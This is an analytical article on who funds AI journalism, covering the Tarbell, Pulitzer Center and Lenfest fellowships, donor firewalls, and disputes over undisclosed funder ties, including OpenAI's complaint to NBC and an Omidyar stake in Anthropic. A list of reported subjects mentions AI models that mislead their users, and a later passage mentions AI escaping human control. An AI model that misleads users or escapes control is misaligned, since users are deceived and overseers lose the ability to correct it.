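The Pulitzer Center funds an investigation and leaves the journalist in their existing job. Its AI Accountability Fellowship offers up to $25,000 over ten months, with training and mentoring. The nine fellows for 2026–27 come from five continents, according to the Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*. Four are freelancers and five already work for news organisations, including Effie Webb, who reports for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London, and Collins Mtika, who runs an investigative centre in Malawi. If all nine receive the maximum, their awards will total $225,000, which is less than Tarbell's grant to a single team at NPR.

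The money comes from the MacArthur and Ford foundations, Luminate, Omidyar Network and others. Journalists propose their own projects within a field the Center defines and report them for their own outlets. Over the first four rounds, according to the Pulitzer Center, 35 fellows reported in 29 countries, a much wider spread than Tarbell's three placement locations.

The fellowship focuses on harms that are already happening. Past fellows have investigated the environmental damage from data centres, governments' use of AI in welfare systems, and gig workers who unknowingly helped train AI for repressive uses. Fellows learn to audit algorithms, which means testing how an algorithm treats different people or cases. At the end of the fellowship, they write up their methods for other reporters. The Center also gives machine-learning grants to journalists who want to use AI as a tool. One project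 it funded mapped the spread of gold mines in the Amazon rainforest.

When it announced its 2026 fellows, the Pulitzer Center accused Big Tech of "capturing media through grantmaking" and of promoting the ideas that AI is inevitable and could cause extinction. It didn't name Tarbell, whose main donor is a philanthropic grantmaker and not a technology company. But it does disagree with many of Tarbell's donors about extinction. The Center treats extinction as a story that suits the companies, presumably because it makes their products sound powerful and draws attention away from present abuses, while those donors regard it as a risk that the companies are creating. Both could be right, since a company can exploit a well-founded fear. Reporters can judge whether a given warning is sound by checking the evidence for it, whoever is paying them.

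In 2026 the Center also began requiring every fellow to develop and carry out an impact plan. Fellows must ask from the start who could use their findings, such as affected communities or policymakers, and how to reach them. They then present their work in forms that suit those audiences. The Center says it wants to "inspire action".

Tarbell does nearly the opposite. It steers would-be advocates elsewhere, and its fellows report what their editors assign, which is a little odd given that Tarbell's donors hope the reporting will make AI safer. The Pulitzer Center is more candid about its purpose, but its rule relies more on the journalist's judgement. Journalists ordinarily can explain an investigation to a legislator, but urging the legislator to pass a particular bill would make them campaigners, and many newsrooms would object. Vox, for example, tells its staff not to demonstrate for or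 donate to causes that could compromise their coverage.

The Pulitzer Center can point to more specific results than Tarbell can. Meta confirmed that it removed 14 Instagram profiles containing AI-generated child sexual exploitation material because of a report by the Brazilian outlet Núcleo. An 18-month investigation with The Markup, a nonprofit news site, found that Match Group had let people accused of sexual assault stay on its dating apps, and a shareholder then sued the company. The Center also credits its fellows with helping to bring about new legislation in Brazil. It selected these examples itself, and only in the Meta case has anyone directly confirmed that the reporting caused the result. It is also easier to show results from reporting on present harms, such as a deleted profile, than to show that an article prevented a catastrophe.

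### Money from AI companies

AI companies also fund journalism, though mostly to help newsrooms use AI rather than investigate it. The Lenfest Institute, a journalism nonprofit in Philadelphia, runs a fellowship that puts AI specialists into newsrooms, and OpenAI is supporting its expansion. In October, the institute's *Lenfest AI Fellow spotlight* (2026) profiled one of the fellows, Dana Chiueh, an engineer at ProPublica. ProPublica receives many tips from the public, some of them sensitive, and Chiueh is working out whether AI can help the staff sort them and stay in touch with the people who sent them. Chiueh's job is to build the tool, though it might well help ProPublica investigate a technology company one day.

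Abu-Fadel noted that OpenAI has also supported the American Journalism Project, which funds local news. In 2024, OpenAI and WAN-IFRA, an association of news publishers, set up a programme to bring OpenAI's technology into 128 newsrooms and make them more efficient, according to The Decoder's *Vox Media and The Atlantic signed licensing agreements with OpenAI*. These programmes may help the newsrooms, and they also bring OpenAI customers and goodwill.

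Licensing deals, in which an AI company pays to use a publisher's articles, are business, not philanthropy. Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, told the Columbia Journalism Review in August 2026 that if the payment seems fair, "you say yes". The Decoder warned that such deals give OpenAI influence over which publishers people see and make partners of those that might otherwise sue it.

Vox Media signed one of these deals in May 2024. It would use OpenAI's technology in its own products, including a tool for finding gifts, according to OpenAI's *A content and product partnership with Vox Media*. That same month, Vox published Piper's story on the exit agreements, so the deal evidently didn't stop it. That is encouraging, but it is one story at one publisher, and outsiders wouldn't know if an editor had quietly decided against another.

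### Choosing among the programmes

| | Who pays | Who chooses the subject | Who edits | What readers can learn about the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarbell fellowship | Tarbell, mainly with Coefficient Giving's money | The host newsroom | The host newsroom | Tarbell asks newsrooms to disclose its support |
| Future Perfect | Vox, with help from donors | Vox's staff, within the section's theme | Vox | Vox adds a notice to stories about a current funder |
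| Pulitzer Center fellowship | Foundations and individuals | The journalist, within the Center's field | The journalist's outlet | The Center names its main funders |
| Lenfest AI fellowship | Lenfest, with support from OpenAI | The newsroom sets a technical problem | Mostly no stories to edit | Lenfest names OpenAI on its website |

Tarbell is usually the best choice for someone who wants to become a full-time AI reporter and can legally work where Tarbell's partners are. Its lowest salary for 2027–28 is $6,250 a month, while the Pulitzer Center pays at most $2,500 a month. The gap matters less to a staff reporter who keeps a salary during the Pulitzer fellowship, or to a freelancer who lives somewhere with a low cost of living.

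The Pulitzer Center is the better choice for an experienced journalist who already has an investigation in mind and an outlet to publish it. It would be very well suited to an investigation of a welfare algorithm, though Tarbell's small grants also cover governments' use of AI. A story on whether a frontier AI company can control its models fits Tarbell's priorities better, and the journalist might struggle to write an impact plan for a harm that hasn't happened.

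Future Perfect offers ordinary jobs only when it has vacancies, so applicants can't count on an opening in a given year. It gives writers more freedom to cover effective altruist subjects than a general newsroom would, but readers and later employers may associate those writers with the movement. The Lenfest fellowship is for people who prefer writing software to writing articles.

Before accepting a donor-funded post, a journalist should ask how the newsroom will describe the funding to readers and whether it would keep paying the salary if the donor pulled out.

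## Whether the funding compromises the reporting

### What the firewalls cover

Tarbell relies on two firewalls, rules that give funders no say over what reporters write. The first separates donors from Tarbell, and Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's communications director, says the grantmaker has "no involvement in coverage decisions". The second separates Tarbell from the newsrooms, and Crosson says Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". Both were answering questions from Semafor's media editor for *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025). People at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media also told Tani that their own editors direct the fellows, though none would discuss the arrangement on the record.

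Tarbell also names its donors. The threshold for being named appears to be $10,000, and Tarbell gives the size of at least some gifts only as a wide range. It asks partner outlets to tell readers about its support, but each outlet decides whether to do so and what to say.

These rules are close to the standard of the Institute for Nonprofit News (INN), an American association of nonprofit newsrooms. Retraction Watch's *Our Editorial Independence Policy* reproduces the INN text, under which a newsroom keeps full authority over its content and gives no donor a right to review or influence it. The podcast Unsettled, which adapted its policy from INN's, names everyone who gives $5,000 or more a year and refuses donors whose interests conflict with its work. The Marshall Project, a well-regarded nonprofit newsroom, has published a list of donors who gave $10,000 or more, so Tarbell's threshold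 wouldn't be unusual.

Tarbell differs more in how much contact its reporters have with their funder. At Votebeat, a nonprofit newsroom that covers elections, reporters "do not speak to funders", an editor there told the Columbia Journalism Review. Tarbell fellows can't avoid that contact, because Tarbell interviews them, teaches them for three months, and may pay for a second year at the newsroom. They therefore have reason to please Tarbell, even though the money originally comes from elsewhere.

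Funding can affect reporting in at least three ways. A funder can dictate a story or demand changes to it. A funder can choose which people and subjects get money. Reporters can censor themselves because they want another grant or don't want to embarrass whoever pays them. A firewall directly prevents only the first of these, and none of Tarbell's critics discussed below has produced an example of it.

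All grantmakers choose people and subjects. *Tarbell Center opens grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2025) describes a call for proposals in which Tarbell expressed particular interest in "leading AI companies and potential harms" and also invited work on how AI might reshape society "(or not)". Tarbell says it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", according to the Washington Examiner.

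But in its 2025 appeal to donors, Tarbell listed journalists' scepticism about AI risk among the reasons newsrooms would fail to cover AI urgently enough. It said journalists were sceptical mainly because few had studied the evidence. Selectors who believe this could favour worried applicants without meaning to, because they would see worry as a sign of knowledge. Well-informed sceptics may still be selected, but outsiders can't see how many are.

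Self-censorship is the hardest form of influence to detect, because a reporter who drops an idea leaves no trace. The best available evidence is whether fellows publish stories their funders might dislike. Tani found that some of the fellows' scoops were positive about AI and that others criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic. A tough investigation of Coefficient Giving by a Tarbell fellow would be stronger evidence of independence.

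Sharene Azmi, INN's communications director, thinks people worry too much about donors. She told the Columbia Journalism Review that critics once made the same complaint about advertisers, and that the industry has been dealing with it for years. Her argument is reasonable for a newsroom with many donors but less reassuring for Tarbell, because losing Coefficient Giving would hurt it much more than losing one advertiser usually hurts a newspaper.

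### OpenAI's complaint about NBC News

In October 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticised it, and covered accusations that the company was using the law to silence its opponents. A Tarbell fellow wrote the article, and one of the nonprofits in it was the Future of Life Institute, a Tarbell donor.

OpenAI complained privately to NBC. According to Tani, who revealed the dispute that December, it objected to who had paid for the story, not to the reporting. NBC then quietly added a disclosure of the connection.

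OpenAI was right that readers should have known about the connection. Civic Tech Guide dates the Future of Life Institute's gift to 2024, well before the story ran. The institute was also a party to the dispute, so its money was more relevant than that of a donor with a general interest in AI. Readers would have learned little from a notice that named only Tarbell, because they would also have needed to know who funds Tarbell.

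The complaint is much weaker as evidence that the money shaped the story. The gift was less than 1% of what Tarbell has received, and nothing suggests that the institute had any part in the article. Tani doesn't mention OpenAI finding any factual errors, and the company declined to comment to him.

Crosson called it "telling" that OpenAI was trying to discredit independent reporting instead of addressing its findings. That is a fair defence of the story's accuracy, but it doesn't explain why the disclosure came late. Bajekal defended Coefficient Giving's outlook, saying leaders across the political spectrum agree that AI could speed up science and economic growth but could also pose unprecedented risks. Bajekal had been executive editor of *Time*, which has hosted four Tarbell fellows. An unnamed executive at another partner outlet accused OpenAI of looking for a conspiracy "instead of inward".

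Tani took a middle position. He thought the fellows had produced real scoops and that OpenAI deserved close scrutiny. But with trust in the media at a record low, he suggested editors think twice before taking in reporters funded by an organisation with an ideological view of the subject. Semafor, his own employer, took on a Tarbell fellow in 2025 and ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani doesn't give the reasons.

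Tani also sought the opinion of a leading thinker on the ethics of nonprofit media, who declined, citing ties to one of the organisations involved.

### The Washington Examiner's review

The dispute between NBC and OpenAI concerns one article. In November 2025 the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, tried to judge the whole 2025 cohort by reviewing articles its fellows had written. It found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. Other stories covered chatbots that might encourage self-harm or eating disorders, leaks of sensitive data, deepfakes, cheating, prejudice in AI models, the energy use of data centres, and models that mislead their users. A handful of articles described benefits of AI, though the same reporters often wrote critical ones as well.

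The Examiner doesn't report how many articles it reviewed, how many concerned safety, or how it decided which were negative. Its review also has no comparison group. Suppose 40% of the fellows' stories were about safety and regulation. That would suggest an unusual emphasis if the figure for other AI reporters at the same outlets were 15%, but not if it were 45%.

Many of the subjects on the list are also ordinary AI news. Deepfakes, cheating and electricity bills worry plenty of people who have never thought about human extinction. The Examiner itself points out that negative headlines attract more readers, which gives editors a reason to run such stories whoever pays the reporter.

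A useful study would compare AI stories by fellows with those by their colleagues at the same newsrooms over the same months. People who didn't know who had written each story would code its subject, its tone and the range of experts it quoted. The researchers would have to account for assignments, since an editor may give a Tarbell fellow every safety story that comes in. Even a large difference in subject wouldn't establish slant, because a reporter can cover safety often and still treat the evidence fairly. The Examiner, Tani and Tarbell's appeal to donors don't cite any study of this kind.

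The review is more useful on funding than on content. For instance, it reports that Open Philanthropy has also funded the Future of Life Institute, so two of Tarbell's donors are less independent of each other than they appear.

### Donors with a stake in Anthropic

The Examiner returned to the subject in September 2026 with *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), which shifted the focus from the donors' beliefs to their links with Anthropic. If a donor owns part of Anthropic, stories that damage OpenAI could make the donor richer.

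Tani describes Open Philanthropy as having ties to Anthropic but doesn't explain them. 凤凰网's *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者，关联媒体曾要求黄仁勋辞职* (2026), a Chinese retelling of an article on the American site ZeroHedge, calls Dustin Moskovitz an early investor in the company. Neither source gives the size of any stake. The Chinese article also puts Coefficient Giving's support for Tarbell at just over $4.7 million, about a fifth of the figure in the Trace database, so its numbers warrant some caution.

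The tie is clearer for Omidyar Network, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic organisation. It isn't on the published lists of Tarbell's donors, but it helps fund the Pulitzer Center's AI fellowship and runs a residency for reporters. In March 2024 it bought $1.5 million of Anthropic shares from the estate of the bankrupt exchange FTX. Those shares were worth more than $55 million when Anthropic went public in November 2026, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网).

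No one can tell from a stake like that which way coverage will lean. A shareholder who is also worried about AI may want reporters to be hard on Anthropic, and strict safety laws could cost both Anthropic and its rivals money. But readers can't weigh any of this unless they know about the stake.

*The New York Times* faced this complaint over Jasmine Sun, who writes about AI. Sun held an Omidyar residency with a $50,000 stipend in the first half of 2026. On 17 November, the *Times* named Sun as a writer for its Opinion section, according to Editor & Publisher's *The New York Times announces new hires in Opinion* (2026). The next day, Anthropic priced its shares for its stock market launch, and the *Times* published an essay by Sun on what Anthropic's employees believe. 凤凰网 reported that the essay didn't mention the stipend.

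Omidyar Network replied that its residents have complete editorial autonomy. When it announced the residency, a spokesperson explained that it was paying journalists because its work on a fairer economy needed strong reporting "from a variety of viewpoints", according to *Omidyar’s Latest Effort to “Reimagine Capitalism”* (2023). ZeroHedge's article included no reply from the *Times* and no direct evidence that an investor had influenced the essay.

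Critics also pointed to Tarbell, which had given Sun a grant. Crosson answered that the grant hadn't funded the *Times* essay, but an August article on data centres, which disclosed it. If that is right, Tarbell's rule worked as intended. Tarbell's link to the essay is also remote: a past grant for a different story, from an organisation whose main donor was reportedly an early investor in Anthropic.

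But the essay should have disclosed the Omidyar stipend, because it was recent, went to Sun personally, and came from a shareholder in the company Sun was writing about. One sentence would have been enough. The *Times* has accepted a similar point before. Semafor found at least a dozen cases in which the columnist Nick Kristof had not disclosed that people in his columns had donated to his abandoned campaign for governor of Oregon. A *Times* spokesman conceded that the paper should have made some of those donations clearer.

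*The Guardian* had a similar problem with an Omidyar Network-funded series on AI and work. It first ran the series without mentioning the Anthropic shares and added a notice later, according to The Daily BS (2026), a partisan American site. At both NBC and, apparently, *The Guardian*, readers learned of a donor's interest only after publication. Outlets seem better at naming their funders than at finding out what else those funders, or the funders' own donors, have at stake.

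That autumn, after Manifund hired Caroline Ellison, the Tarbell Center returned the $28,650 it had raised through the site and announced that it would no longer accept funding or advertise there. The refund probably also ended a small conflict of interest, since Marius Hobbhahn, a source for several fellows, had recommended one of the donations. The decision suggests that Tarbell will turn down money to protect its reputation, at least when the sum is small. The refund was about 0.1% of what it has raised.

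### *Transformer* and Nvidia's chief executive

Tarbell publishes *Transformer* itself, without a host newsroom as an intermediary. In *Jensen Huang should resign* (Hashim, 2026), published on 9 November 2026, *Transformer*'s editor called on the head of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to step down.

Huang had just admitted to an affair. Press reports linked him to Alice Huang, until recently a senior executive at Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer. US officials reportedly suspected her of spying for China. Hashim argued that Huang should go even if the suspicion was false, because a relationship with a customer's executive is a conflict of interest. Hashim also thought Huang had misled investors, employees and the public by telling Bloomberg in October that his dealings with her were "completely normal".

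Huang resigned three days after the editorial (Fried, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Jensen out*). The board unanimously reinstated him on 23 November. It said that information from the US government had left it confident he posed no risk to national security (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*). The editorial probably had little to do with the resignation, since much larger outlets had been reporting on the affair for weeks and Nvidia's share price had already fallen.

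Critics cited the editorial, along with Sun's essay, as a sign of what the donors' money buys. But Hashim's main reasons would apply to the head of any large company, and other commentators agreed with him. For example, Casey Newton's *Jensen wants to come back* (Newton, 2026) welcomed the cold reception to Huang's attempt to return. Newton isn't an independent check, however, because his show with NPR has a Tarbell grant.

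Transformer says on its ethics page that its funders don't choose, review or influence its stories, and that its views aren't those of Tarbell or the fellows. It promises to disclose the relationship when it reports on a funder, a promise that doesn't cover Nvidia. It also promises to put criticisms to their subjects before publication. The editorial quotes earlier statements from Huang and Nvidia but no response to the call for his resignation, so readers can't tell whether Hashim asked for one.

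None of this breaks the firewall, but it does make the fellows' work harder. A Tarbell fellow who asks Nvidia for comment is now funded by an organisation whose own publication called for Nvidia's chief executive to go, and Nvidia's press office may not care that *Transformer* has a separate editor. *Transformer*'s call for his removal also conflicts somewhat with Sawyer Bernath's warning that people who want to be vocal advocates should work somewhere other than Tarbell.

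### A mission and a claim to neutrality

In a job advert, the Tarbell Center said it wanted to support "fact-based reporting and diverse perspectives". In its appeal to donors, it said it wanted the press to treat AI with at least as much urgency as climate change, and every major newsroom to have a team with a deep understanding of AI's risks to society. An organisation can hold both aims, but they conflict when the evidence on a risk is weak or disputed.

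Critics can object to the funding without showing that a funder dictated any story. Suppose OpenAI's investors funded a fellowship because they thought journalists were too frightened of AI. The fellowship would choose the applicants, train them for three months and pay their salaries at NBC, but it would leave every editorial decision to NBC, as Tarbell's firewall does. Many people who trust Tarbell would distrust that programme, even if each of its stories were accurate, because over several years it would change who covers AI and what they find worth covering. Readers who see only NBC's name on an article have no way to notice that influence.

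Tarbell's supporters can answer that a newsroom that turns the money down has fewer people covering AI, and they depend more on what the companies choose to announce, so refusing doesn't make the newsroom neutral. Every editor decides that some subjects deserve a full-time reporter, and that decision doesn't determine what the reporter will find. People can also take the risk seriously without being certain about it. Transformer, the most opinionated part of Tarbell, claims only a "non-negligible chance" that society is close to transformative AI, and says it doesn't know how likely that is.

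How much the donors' outlook matters probably depends on the story. A reporter's opinion about extinction has no bearing on whether OpenAI sent those subpoenas. But a reporter writing about whether AI could escape human control has to examine the donors' main belief. The comparison with climate change is weakest for articles like this, because climate reporters can start from decades of measurements, while experts still disagree widely about when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it would be.

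Tarbell could remove some of the doubt by publishing anonymous figures on what its applicants thought about AI risk before it accepted or rejected them. It would help even more if a fellow published a careful article arguing that the danger is exaggerated, and Tarbell then paid for that fellow's second year.
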